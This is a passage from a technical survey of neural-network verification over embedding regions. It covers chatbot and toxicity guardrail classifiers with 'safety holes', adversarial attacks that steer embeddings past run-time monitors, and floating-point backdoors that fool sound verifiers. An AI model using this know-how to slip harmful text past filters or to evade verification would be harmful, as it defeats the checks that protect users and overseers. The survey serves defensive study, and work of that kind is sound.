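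| Adversarial, on the boxes themselves | 45.1% | 92.4% | 82.2% | 93.5% |

Adversarial training on the boxes lowers accuracy by about one percentage point and greatly increases the number of proofs. Adding rewordings to the training data doesn't help and sharply lowers the medical figure. This is plausible because the extra sentences fix the network's answer at only a few more points, while the property must hold at every point between and around them.

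Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the rewordings mattered most. The robot figures support this only weakly, since training on plain cubes already achieves most of the gain. For medical queries, the head trained on reworded boxes has a large advantage on the Polyjuice boxes but leads by only two to four percentage points on the boxes built from character-level rewordings. With ERAN as the verifier, the head trained on cubes did better on every type of medical box. Attacking the head during training seems to matter more than the exact shape of the region, at least at this size.

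The verifier checked the same boxes the head was trained on. The proofs are still valid, but the percentages are probably higher than they would be for boxes around new questions.

### Boxes that fail and boxes that time out

When Marabou fails to prove a box safe, the box may contain a counterexample or Marabou may have run out of time. α,β-CROWN proved 88.4% of the medical boxes in the last row of the table safe, while Marabou proved 82.2%. A sound verifier can't prove a false property, so at least 6% of the boxes were safe even though Marabou had not proved them so. The article also says that Marabou proved more boxes than α,β-CROWN, but its own comparison contradicts this.

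The verification competition's safeNLP benchmark consists of 1,080 boxes from this project, each around one positive sentence and its rewordings. The heads being verified had adversarial training on such boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, decided every query in 2026. They verified 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662 (61%), which a faster verifier therefore could not verify either.

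A program that follows the network's gradient can find the counterexamples easily. SuperSimple, which begins with an attack, found all 662, while SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found only 203. This difference would be expected if the failures lie near a few corners that random points rarely reach, though SobolBox may have had other difficulties. None of the tools can determine whether a real sentence could have an embedding there.

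Robot questions are much harder to verify than medical queries, probably because the negative class of the robot dataset contains sentences such as "Are you a chump?" that differ from a robot question by a single word. The boundary between the classes must therefore run very close to the positive sentences. Few non-medical queries resemble a medical one so closely.

### Rewordings that change the meaning

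The boxes make sense only if the rewordings keep the original meaning, and Vicuna's often did not. When asked to rephrase the medical query "Hair loss!", Vicuna produced "Baldness is upon thee!" and four similar lines. It also added causes the user had not mentioned, such as low blood sugar for a query about a headache after skipping meals.

Two people checked 290 rewordings for Casadio and colleagues. For robot questions, one judged that 20% of Vicuna's rewordings no longer deserved the positive label, and the other judged that 24% did not. For medical queries, the figures were 4% and zero, though one of the two was unsure about a quarter of the rewordings. At most 5% of sentences with mechanical changes, such as typing errors and repeated words, had clearly changed class. These figures are rough because each is based on 50 to 110 sentences and the two people often disagreed about which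 sentences had changed class.

Casadio and colleagues then built boxes from all three kinds of rewording together, used Marabou as the verifier, and reported all their measures for these boxes. For the rows marked "filtered", they first removed every rewording whose embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.6 or less to the original's.

| Questions | Training of the head | Boxes proved | Rewordings inside proved boxes | Boxes with a wrong-class sentence |
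|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | ordinary | 2.6% | 2.9% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot | adversarial | 15.9% | 19.0% | 1 of 3,400 |
| Robot | adversarial, filtered | 21.9% | 21.7% | 3 of 3,400 |
| Medical | ordinary | 58.7% | 58.8% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical | adversarial | 70.6% | 70.1% | 0 of 989 |
| Medical | adversarial, filtered | 73.5% | 70.6% | 0 of 989 |

The share of rewordings inside proved boxes follows the share of proved boxes almost exactly. The number of rewordings counted, 44,013 for robot questions and 15,530 for medical queries, equals the number that Casadio and colleagues generated before filtering, so they appear to have tested the boxes on the same rewordings they used to build them. A box always contains the sentences that set its bounds, so proving 70% of the boxes would automatically capture about 70% of those rewordings, and the column would not measure how well the boxes cover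 new sentences.

The embedding error is at most 0.09%, partly because its denominator is large. The count of wrong-class sentences changes with the network even when the boxes stay the same, which suggests that only proved boxes contribute to it. Marabou proved about 744 robot boxes in the filtered case, and dividing a count of three by those boxes alone gives 0.4%.

The measure also misses the errors that the two human judges found. It detects only sentences from the negative class, and rewordings of them, that fall into a positive box. A rewording of a positive sentence counts as positive even if it has lost the original meaning, and the box is built to contain it. Vicuna generated between three and four rewordings per robot question. If one in five is no longer a robot question and the errors are independent, more than half of the unfiltered boxes contain at least one such rewording. Errors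 probably cluster on sentences that are hard to rephrase, so the true share may be lower, but it is unlikely to be close to 0.09%.

The filter may remove some of these sentences. It discards a third of Vicuna's rewordings of robot questions and less than 1% of the word-level ones, and the boxes around the remaining sentences are smaller and easier to verify. But it measures similarity from the embeddings, so it can't detect a sentence that the encoder has embedded in the wrong place. Human judges also rated far fewer rewordings as close in meaning than the cosine similarities suggested.

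Some of the errors come from the data. One training sentence, "are robot you you a", is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, but the rules for word order could easily produce a similar sentence from a real robot question.

Larger encoders did not help. With two GPT-based encoders of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified at most 12% of the robot boxes and 25% of the medical ones, even after adversarial training. The boxes in these embedding spaces have far larger volumes, so the head is more likely to misclassify some point inside them.

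The best evidence that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar questions comes from an ordinary test. On reworded questions from the robot test set, the head with ordinary training recognised 71.9% of the positive ones, and the head trained on the boxes recognised 94.7%. The head trained on the boxes also raised more false alarms, with 81.3% of its positive answers correct, compared with 94.8% for the other head. Casadio and colleagues would accept this for a filter in front of a chatbot, because an unnecessary refusal does less harm than a missed question about the chatbot's identity.

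### Filters for toxic text

Companies use guardrail classifiers to screen what users send to a language model and what the model replies. Kezins and colleagues trained three, starting from BERT (an older text encoder), GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 10,000 harmful exchanges from Toxigen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, and drew boxes around their embeddings. Each classifier ends in one linear score and a sigmoid, so the closed form for a linear score gives an exact answer for every box, however large the encoder is.

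The study used two thresholds for calling a text toxic. The "optimal" threshold best balances catching harmful texts and passing harmless ones, on a test set with 100 of each. The "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score of any harmful text in that set, so it catches all 100.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (chance that a harmful text outscores a harmless one) | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
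| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| One box around all harmful prompts | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes around clusters | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful prompts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Harmful test prompts caught at the optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Gaussian mixture, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
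| Gaussian mixture, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

Every configuration returned SAT at both thresholds, so each classifier has points in its harmful regions that it would let through. Kezins and colleagues call these points "safety holes" and infer that red-teaming, in which people try to break a filter, can't replace verification.

Casadio and colleagues had the same result with regions of this size. In 30 dimensions, their single box around a whole class never passed verification, and at most about 6% of their boxes around clusters did. Llama's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, which makes failure even more likely.

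A classifier can perform well even when its box covers few harmful prompts. Llama separates harmful from harmless texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9937, but its single box contained only 23% of held-out harmful prompts. Splitting the data into clusters raised this to 28% at best and included more harmless texts. A proof for the Llama box would therefore not have applied to about three quarters of similar harmful prompts.

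### Failures that ordinary testing had found

Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the prompts they had used to build the boxes, to find out what caused the SAT answers. Some of these prompts scored as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below both thresholds. One example they give is a list of sexist remarks followed by an innocuous reply about local news. They take the low scores as confirmation that the SAT answers reflect real misclassifications rather than artefacts of the boxes' shape.

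The low scores make verification unnecessary for the single boxes. Each box contains all 10,000 prompts by construction, so any prompt that scores below the threshold is a counterexample. Running the classifier on the prompts finds it and provides a readable text, which the verifier does not.

The result could have been predicted from the small test set. At the optimal threshold, BERT and GPT-2 missed about 15% of the harmful test prompts, so they would be expected to miss well over a thousand of the 10,000. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score among the 100 test prompts. If those prompts are a random sample, the chance that none of the 10,000 scores lower is about 1%.

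The result for the clusters is less clear because the clustering method, HDBSCAN, leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so the prompts with the lowest scores may lie outside all the boxes. The SAT answers could then come from other misclassified prompts or from corners of the boxes that contain no prompts. Kezins and colleagues give one verdict for each set of boxes and don't report how many boxes passed. A more informative experiment would remove every prompt that scores below the threshold, redraw the boxes and check them again. A SAT answer would then identify a low-scoring point that testing the prompts had not found, although it might be a point that no text can produce.

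For GPT-2, a proof would have been undesirable, because a classifier that passed verification on its single box would have to block 44 of the 100 harmless test texts. The box had a precision of 56%, but Kezins and colleagues define precision as the share of harmless texts that stay outside the box. Under the usual definition, the share of texts in the box that are harmful, precision would be about 65%.

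### Certificates from Gaussian mixtures

Since every set of boxes failed, the positive results of Kezins and colleagues all come from the Gaussian mixtures that they fitted to the harmful embeddings. A linear score of a normally distributed vector is itself normally distributed, which makes the calculation short. Let the score be a · w + b, and let component k have weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. Under this component, the score has

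mean m_k = a · μ_k + b and variance v_k = aᵀΣ_k a.

The sigmoid exceeds the threshold τ exactly when the score exceeds t = ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The share of the fitted distribution that the classifier catches is therefore

π_1 Φ((m_1 − t)/√v_1) + … + π_K Φ((m_K − t)/√v_K),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

At the optimal threshold this gives 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues call these figures certified probabilities. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but it gives no guarantee about prompts. At the pessimistic threshold, for example, BERT's share rounds to 1.00, yet at least one of the prompts used for the fit scores 0.070, well below the threshold of 0.13. Up to 50 of the 10,000 prompts could score below the threshold without changing the rounded figure.

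BERT's mixture has only one component, with a full covariance matrix, so the mean and variance of the score under the mixture equal those of the 10,000 scores before the sigmoid. The certificate amounts to the area above the threshold under a bell curve with that mean and variance. Counting the prompts that score above the threshold would take less work and wouldn't assume a bell curve.

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve seems to matter. The two BERT figures together imply a curve centred at a sigmoid value of about 0.49 or 0.50, just above the optimal threshold of 0.48, which explains why the share falls from 100% to 55% between the thresholds. But BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test prompts at 0.48, which would be extremely unlikely if the true share were 55%. Either the scores don't follow a bell curve or the test prompts differ from the 10,000.

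Llama's figure is also doubtful. Its mixture ignores correlations between dimensions within each component, so the predicted distribution of scores can be much too wide or too narrow. Under the mixture, 20% of harmful prompts would score below the threshold of 0.80, but none of the 100 test prompts did.

Those 100 prompts support a stronger statement without any model of the embeddings. The threshold of 0.80 is the lowest of their scores, so if the prompts are a random sample, Wilks's theorem gives 95% confidence that at least 97% of further prompts from the same source would score 0.80 or more. The same holds for BERT and GPT-2 at their pessimistic thresholds, although those thresholds also let through far fewer of the harmless texts. The statement covers only hate speech of the kind in Toxigen. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge the same restriction for the mixtures and the boxes, since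 a type of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts, such as encouragement of self-harm, has no region and receives no certificate.

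## What a proof about embeddings says about real inputs

A proof over a box of embeddings covers every input whose embedding lies in the box, including inputs that nobody has seen. A counterexample establishes less, because it may be a point that no real input produces.

### Testing whether a proof applies

Suppose a verifier has proved a property ψ of the head's output on a region R. Then for every input x,

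if enc(x) is in R, then ψ(f(x)) holds.

This requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, and one can test the condition when an input arrives. The classifier computes the embedding anyway, so for ResNet18 the test adds only 1,024 comparisons, two per dimension.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, built a verification method around this test. They applied it to a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for an autonomous car. They drew a minimum-to-maximum box around the training images' values in a late layer and checked the remaining layers for all values inside it. A monitor would raise a warning whenever a new image's values fell outside the box, because the proof doesn't apply to that image.

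In this way they proved that the network never outputs a suggestion to steer far to the left when the road bends right, but they could not rule out a suggestion to drive straight ahead. They suspected that the network itself was the main cause, but they also found that boxes were often too loose, so in some cases they recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons as well.

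This helps in the running example, where the three trucks have differences w_1 − w_2 of 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Requiring the difference to stay between 1.5 and 2.5 halves the area of the minimum-to-maximum box and removes the corner (2, 1.5). The worst violation of predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears then drops from 0.4 to 0. The strict inequality still fails because the two concepts tie at (3, 1.5).

One can often evaluate the property itself at run time. For ResNet18, wheels > ears is a single linear inequality in the embedding, so checking it for one photograph takes about 512 multiplications, whether or not the photograph's embedding lies in the box. Mangal and colleagues suggest using such run-time checks to detect misclassifications and attacks. Hu and colleagues propose a looser check that compares a new input's concept scores with scores recorded earlier for correct and incorrect behaviour.

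With such checks in place, a proof mainly helps by showing developers before deployment that no input in the box can violate the property. A proof is harder to replace for properties about pairs of inputs, because nobody can run the head on every neighbour of an embedding.

### Images with misleading embeddings

The test for membership examines the embedding and not the image, so it can't detect an encoder's mistakes. An attacker can cause such mistakes on purpose. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review from 2019, describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that starts from an image x, picks a target image t of another class, and searches for an altered image x′ that solves

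minimise ‖enc(x′) − enc(t)‖ subject to |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The result looks like x but has an embedding similar to that of t. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from such internal representations, the images resembled t.

Suppose x is a photograph of a dog and t is a photograph of a truck whose embedding lies well inside the truck box. If the attack brings the embedding of the altered dog photograph close enough to that of t, it lies in the box too. A proof that the head classifies every point in the box as "truck" then guarantees that it misclassifies the altered photograph. The property wheels > ears also holds, since the concept scores come from the same embedding, and the monitor raises no warning.

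An attack can also move an image's representation out of the region for its true class. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports measurements of this in the last convolutional layer of several image networks. The representations of many attacked images lay far from those of real images of the original class, and the great majority had moved towards the target class. A monitor would detect an image whose representation ended up between the two regions, but not one whose representation reached the target class's region.

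*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) says it is straightforward to construct pairs of images with completely different content and nearly identical embeddings. The networks were trained in the standard way and, like ResNet18, had a linear head on the last embedding.

These attacks also make it harder to dismiss counterexamples as "noise" in the region. Dismissing them is reasonable if the inputs are ordinary photographs, but an attacker who can steer a photograph's embedding to that of another image may also be able to steer it to a counterexample. Counterexamples close to real embeddings are more plausible targets than those far from all data, which are probably out of reach. Running the attacks with the solver's counterexamples as targets would show which of them an attacker could use.

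### The cost of bounding the encoder

Extending a proof to changes in the image requires a bound on the encoder's output. Let S be a set that contains enc(x′) for every image x′ within ε of a photograph x. If S lies inside R, a proof over R covers all those images.

One way to obtain S is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that

‖enc(x) − enc(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′.

In the running example, the truck at (3, 1) is 0.5 from the nearest face of the minimum-to-maximum box. With L = 10, the proof would cover every change to its photograph with a Euclidean length of up to 0.05. The truck at (2, 0.5) is on a corner of the box, so its limit is 0. In 512 dimensions a box has 1,024 faces, each with at least one training image on it, so up to half of the 2,000 photographs used to build a truck box could also have a limit of 0. Enlarging the box would raise these limits but make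 the property harder to prove.

A useful value of L is hard to obtain. For a plain ReLU network, a valid L is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. Errors in these norms multiply. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found that simple formulas overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, which inflated the product by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

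Even with accurate norms, the product assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. One network Murray tested was trained to keep L small, and it classified 57.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Only 36.0% were both correct and certified against changes of length 0.141. A change of that length, spread evenly over the image, moves each colour value by less than one of its 255 steps. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the images were not robust. Another 20.5% were neither certified nor refuted, so the bound was probably loose. The network has only dense layers, which partly explains its low accuracy.

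Murray notes that recent work applies Lipschitz certification to models with a billion parameters, so size alone is no longer the obstacle. But developers have to build and train the encoder for certification, and the developers of CLIP and ResNet18 did not. General-purpose verifiers don't need a special encoder, but the vision transformers in the competition are far smaller than CLIP's. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

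Cheng and colleagues considered bounding the late layer over all images instead, with each pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. The resulting region is sound, but in their experience verification over it always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

### A plane, a ship and a frog

Proofs about concepts are sound only relative to the concept representation map. For ResNet18, that map includes the affine map into CLIP's space. Mangal and colleagues show two photographs whose mapped embeddings differ noticeably from the embeddings CLIP itself produces.

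| Photograph | ResNet18's prediction | CLIP's prediction | Prediction from the mapped embedding with CLIP's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | ship | plane | ship |
| Ship | frog | ship | frog |

They present the two cases as evidence that the spaces are not "faithfully aligned", which would require the mapped embedding to equal CLIP's embedding for every image. But the mapped embedding gives the same answer as ResNet18 both times, so the map may be carrying over ResNet18's mistakes accurately. If ResNet18's encoder gives a ship an embedding like a frog's, a good map should produce a CLIP embedding like a frog's too. Faithful alignment would be possible only if the encoder preserved everything about an image that CLIP's embedding captures. Two photographs aren't enough to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the map and how much from the encoder.

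Either way, the concept scores describe ResNet18's embedding, which can represent something very different from what the photograph shows. The embedding of the ship that ResNet18 misclassifies as a frog could satisfy all 17 frog predicates, such as wet > metallic. The classifier would then pass the test of predicting "frog" for the right reasons, even though the photograph shows a ship.

Mangal and colleagues reply that they don't need faithful alignment, because they validate the mapped concept scores directly on test images. This is reasonable, but the result is statistical. RIVAL10 has about 500 test images per class. If a predicate held on all 500, one could be 95% confident that it holds on at least 99.4% of further images from the same source. A proof over a box establishes the inequality for every embedding in the box, but it adds no evidence that the concept scores match what people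 see.

Cheng and colleagues included this uncertainty in their guarantee. They trained a small network to detect, for example, a right bend in the road from the late-layer neurons. Their proof covers the images in which this detector detects a bend. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the detector misses it, they state that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network being verified behaves safely on all the training images that the detector misses.

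That figure can be misleadingly high when the concept is rare. Suppose the road bends right in 1% of images and the detector misses half of them. Then γ is 0.005 and the guarantee holds with probability 99.5%, although the proof covers only half of the bends. The share of bends that the detector misses would be more informative.

How much a mistake matters depends on whether the concept is the rule's condition or its conclusion. In the steering example the concept is the condition, so the proof doesn't cover images whose bends are missed, while false detections only make it cover more images than necessary. In predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, the concept is the conclusion. A false detection is then the more serious mistake, because the property counts as satisfied for an image in which ears are more prominent than wheels. If the map misses plainly visible wheels, the result is a spurious counterexample.

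Some concepts can't be recovered from late layers. When Cheng and colleagues trained a detector to identify vehicles in adjacent lanes from a late layer, it did little better than chance. They explain that late layers tend to discard information that the network doesn't use for its output. Rules about adjacent traffic therefore can't be checked at that layer, but it is useful to know that a driving network has discarded this information.

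### What the sample leaves out

A region drawn around a sample reflects the conditions under which the sample was collected. Cheng and colleagues used images from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany, with some variation in weather and lane. Their proof covers images of a city street only if those images happen to produce neuron values in the same ranges.

The monitor is also the best way to address this objection. Cheng and colleagues recommend using it even without a proof, because a value outside the recorded range suggests that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

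But the monitor can miss an unfamiliar input because it checks only the embedding. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) illustrates how a single minimum-to-maximum box can also contain the embedding of an input unlike any in the data. In the running example, a combine harvester with the embedding (2.2, 1.4) would raise no warning. The proved property still holds for the harvester, but if the property is that the head outputs "truck", the proof guarantees that the harvester is misclassified.

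Frequent warnings are also a problem. As calculated earlier, a box around 2,000 trucks may miss about half of all new ones, each of which would trigger a warning. Even if the box contained 99% of ordinary images, a camera that takes 30 images per second would trigger a warning about every three seconds, assuming misses are independent. Larger boxes would trigger fewer warnings but admit more harvesters.

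A monitor of this kind would hardly work for the toxicity filters of Kezins and colleagues. Harmless texts are supposed to fall outside the filters' regions, so either a harmless message or an unfamiliar kind of harmful text could trigger a warning. The chatbot questions of Casadio and colleagues pose the same problem.

### Rounding and the order of addition

The proofs described so far treat the head as a function on real numbers, but computers round. The common 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 significant binary digits. It therefore can't represent 2²⁴ + 1, and rounds the sum to 2²⁴. This makes the order of operations matter:

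(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

In the 64-bit format, both results are 1. A class score in ResNet18's head is the sum of 512 products and a bias. The order in which a machine adds these terms depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images it processes at once.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) adds that different algorithms for the same convolution give different outputs, and that the differences are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

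Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier is not necessarily practically sound. For example, a neuron might add 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴. In this order, every step is exact and the result is 512, so a verifier that follows it computes the interval [512, 512]. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ loses every 1 to rounding and returns 0.

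Szász and colleagues used such neurons to build backdoors into a digit classifier that was 98.11% accurate. The neuron detects how the machine computes and makes the network give wrong answers under certain conditions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of the altered networks was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the altered networks with 100 test images. One of the four backdoors responds to the number format. The other three respond to the order of addition and are increasingly hard to detect. A verifier passed if it certified none of the images.

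| Verifiers | Number format | Order, easy | Order, harder | Order, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | failed | passed | failed | failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | failed | passed | passed | failed |

No verifier passed all four tests. Szász and colleagues attribute the passes in the "harder" column to luck, since wider intervals or a different order inside the verifier may have covered the bad output. The hardest backdoor activated in none of the eight environments they tried, so missing it matters less in practice. The other three each activated in at least one.

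The results matter for the proofs about embeddings. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN are part of α,β-CROWN, and DeepPoly and DeepZ are part of ERAN, which Casadio and colleagues used. Szász and colleagues did not test Marabou, but Murray lists it among the tools that assume real arithmetic.

All of these networks were sabotaged, and rounding does far less harm in ordinary ones. Murray searched for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that assumes real arithmetic, and found them for three normally trained networks, but only for changes of length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. An attack on the certified test images found none at the usual sizes of change.

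Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the large numbers leave too few digits to represent small differences between scores, and the attack refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates. After similar changes to the CIFAR-10 network, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%. Rounding therefore matters to anyone who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier.

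For a linear head the repair is simple. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the most extreme result over all orders of addition is NP-hard, but a proof needs only a bound that holds for every order. Murray uses a standard one. If a computer adds n products in a format with relative rounding error u, the result differs from the exact sum by at most

((1 + u)ⁿ − 1) · Σ_i |a_i w_i|,

apart from a tiny term for numbers close to zero. In the 32-bit format u is 2⁻²⁴, so for 512 products the factor is about 0.00003. If the absolute products add up to at most 100 for each class, each score is off by at most about 0.003 and the difference between two scores by about 0.006, with a little more for the biases. In the linear program for predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears, one can then replace the 0 in the class constraint with −0.01. The proof would cover every embedding in the box that the deployed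 head classifies as a truck, including those that exact arithmetic would narrowly assign to another class.

Rounding in the encoder needs no allowance if the monitor tests the embedding that the head actually receives, but rounding in the solver does, because a verifier that computes in floating point can also give wrong results near the boundary.

This protection reduces the share of inputs that can be certified more for deeper networks, because rounding errors grow from layer to layer. When Murray included rounding in the certificates, the share of certified images barely changed for MNIST, from 95.7% to 95.5%, but fell from 46.1% to 18.9% for CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a 64-bit run of itself raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 33.0%.

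The bound is of little use in 16-bit arithmetic, because the factor for 512 products is 0.28 and the possible error would exceed most margins. It also assumes standard rounding, and Murray leaves specialised hardware and fused operations to future work. Another option is to translate the network into C and run a software verifier on it. According to Murray, such verifiers solve few instances of a benchmark whose networks have up to 170,000 parameters. The safeNLP heads have only about 4,200 parameters, so software verifiers may be able to verify them.

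## Other ways to specify and assure a perception model

Suppose a car must brake when a stop sign is ahead. Nobody can write "a stop sign is ahead" as a formula over pixels, so every method of checking this requirement replaces the phrase with something a computer can evaluate. A region of embeddings is one replacement, and the table compares it with five others.

| Approach | What replaces "a stop sign is ahead" | What a successful check covers | What the user must trust |
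|---|---|---|---|
| Region of embeddings | a box around the embeddings of known stop signs | every input whose embedding lies in the box | the encoder and the sample behind the box |
| Reference network | the answer of a second network | every pixel vector that the second network accepts | the second network |
| Generative model | the pictures that a generator draws | every picture from the chosen codes | the realism and variety of the pictures |
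| Translation from plain language | the area that an object detector marks in one photograph | a set of changes to that photograph | the language model and the detector |
| Run-time check | a similarity score above a threshold | the inputs that arrive, one at a time | the score, the threshold and the response to an alarm |
| Perception contract | a limit on the perception error | the behaviour of the whole car, within a model | the limit and the model |

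### A second network as the predicate

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a neural network decide whether the condition of a rule holds. Let f be the network that controls the car, and let g be a network whose only task is to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes

for all x: g(x) = "yes" ⇒ f(x) = "decelerate".

Conspec similarly allows a separate network to serve as its concept representation map. To check the rule, Xie and colleagues write the neurons of both networks as constraints over the same input x. A solver then searches for an x at which g outputs "yes" and f does not output a command to decelerate.

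They had to extend Marabou because it accepted only one network per query. Other researchers merged their networks into a single file, a workaround that *VNN-LIB 2.0* makes unnecessary. Users supply each network's file when calling the solver, so they could also replace g with a better sign detector without rewriting the query.

A proof shows that f brakes wherever g detects a sign. If both networks overlook faded signs, the property can hold even though the car drives past them without braking. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could provide reference networks. "Stop sign" would then mean the same thing for every manufacturer, but manufacturers might train their networks to agree with the reference even where it is wrong.

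The rule also covers every pixel vector, including noise that g happens to accept as a stop sign. Each such vector is a counterexample unless f brakes for it too. To exclude noise, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder, a network a that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Autoencoders usually reconstruct familiar images better than unfamiliar ones, so the rule can be limited to images with a small reconstruction error:

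for all x: |x_i − a(x)_i| ≤ ε in every coordinate i ⇒ the original property holds at x.

Without the autoencoder, the counterexamples for handwritten digits often looked like random noise, while the two published examples found with it look much more like digits.

The experiments used very small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons, and traffic signs reduced to 16 × 16 pixels. For handwritten digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case but one, which timed out. For traffic signs, it proved that every classifier agreed with its reference network whenever that network recognised its class. Xie and colleagues attribute this success to the low resolution, but some reference networks may never output "yes", which would make the property hold trivially. The reference networks had only five neurons in each hidden layer, and most of their training images showed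 other signs. Finding one image that a reference network accepts would rule this out for that network.

### A generator as the region

A generative model G turns a short vector z, called a latent code, into an image. If G draws stop signs, one can choose a region Z of codes and require

for all z in Z: f(G(z)) = "stop sign".

Every point of the region now decodes to a picture, so a person can look at a counterexample. This avoids the part of the embedding gap that makes counterexamples in a text classifier's embedding space unreadable. The developer needs to repair the classifier if the picture clearly shows a stop sign, and the generator if it shows a grey smear or a speed limit sign.

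A proof is harder to interpret because it doesn't show what the generator leaves out. If the generator produces only clean, well-lit stop signs, the property is easy to prove. The generator G and the classifier f can also make matching mistakes. If G produces a speed limit sign instead of a stop sign and f classifies it as a stop sign, the property still holds at that point.

Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, use generators for testing rather than proof. One of their requirements is that a car must not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. They first prompted the image generator Flux for scenes with a vehicle in that position, but some pictures had cars driving in the wrong direction, and the camera position varied. They then added a small set of new weights to Flux and trained only these on images from the driving dataset that met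 the same condition. The new scenes looked more like the dataset's images. A test fails if the driving network accelerates on one of the generated images.

They derived this requirement from a Virginia traffic law against following too closely. They made it apply in fewer situations than the law and demand less, so that any violation of it would also break the law. This works at normal speeds. But below 18 km/h, a car covers less than 10 metres in two seconds, so it can be within 10 metres of the vehicle ahead and still keep the two-second distance they use to interpret the law. A test can therefore also fail because the requirement was badly chosen.

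Flux is far larger than any network in the verification competition, so a proof needs a much smaller generator. Many generators also use the sigmoid, which verifiers for ReLU networks cannot encode exactly. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) encloses such S-shaped functions between straight pieces and refines the pieces where necessary.

### Encoder, decoder and classifier in one query

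Verifiers can handle a complete chain of small networks. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, studied a wireless system that sends a compressed description of an image instead of the image itself. An encoder E turns the image into 16, 32 or 64 numbers. The receiver's decoder D turns these back into an image, and a classifier F assigns it a class. The property is

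for all s, n and e within their bounds: F(D(E(blur(x, s)) + n + e)) = F(x).

Here s is the strength of a blur, n is noise from an attacker and e is ordinary noise in the radio channel. Because the image x is fixed, the region is a neighbourhood of one image's code, and a proof does not cover everything the decoder could generate.

To bound n, Le and colleagues train a network that generates attacks, then use integer programming to find the smallest and largest noise it can add to each transmitted number. The resulting box also contains noise that the attack network cannot produce, so when their tool finds a counterexample in the box, it searches for an input to the attack network that causes the same kind of failure. A similar step would help with boxes of embeddings, but it would require a model of which points are possible.

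Le and colleagues checked 600 properties, half on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and half on CIFAR-10. They proved 263, or 44%, and found counterexamples to 291. Of the 300 CIFAR-10 properties, 232 have counterexamples, so at most 68 of the proofs are for CIFAR-10. The 600 properties come from only 20 images, each combined with ten ranges of attack and three limits on the attacker's power.

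In a further experiment, they varied the number of values the system transmits. The table gives the verifier NeuralSAT's results on 300 properties for each number of values.

| Numbers transmitted | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 | 105 | 45 |
| 32 | 13 | 95 | 192 |
| 64 | 1 | 94 | 205 |

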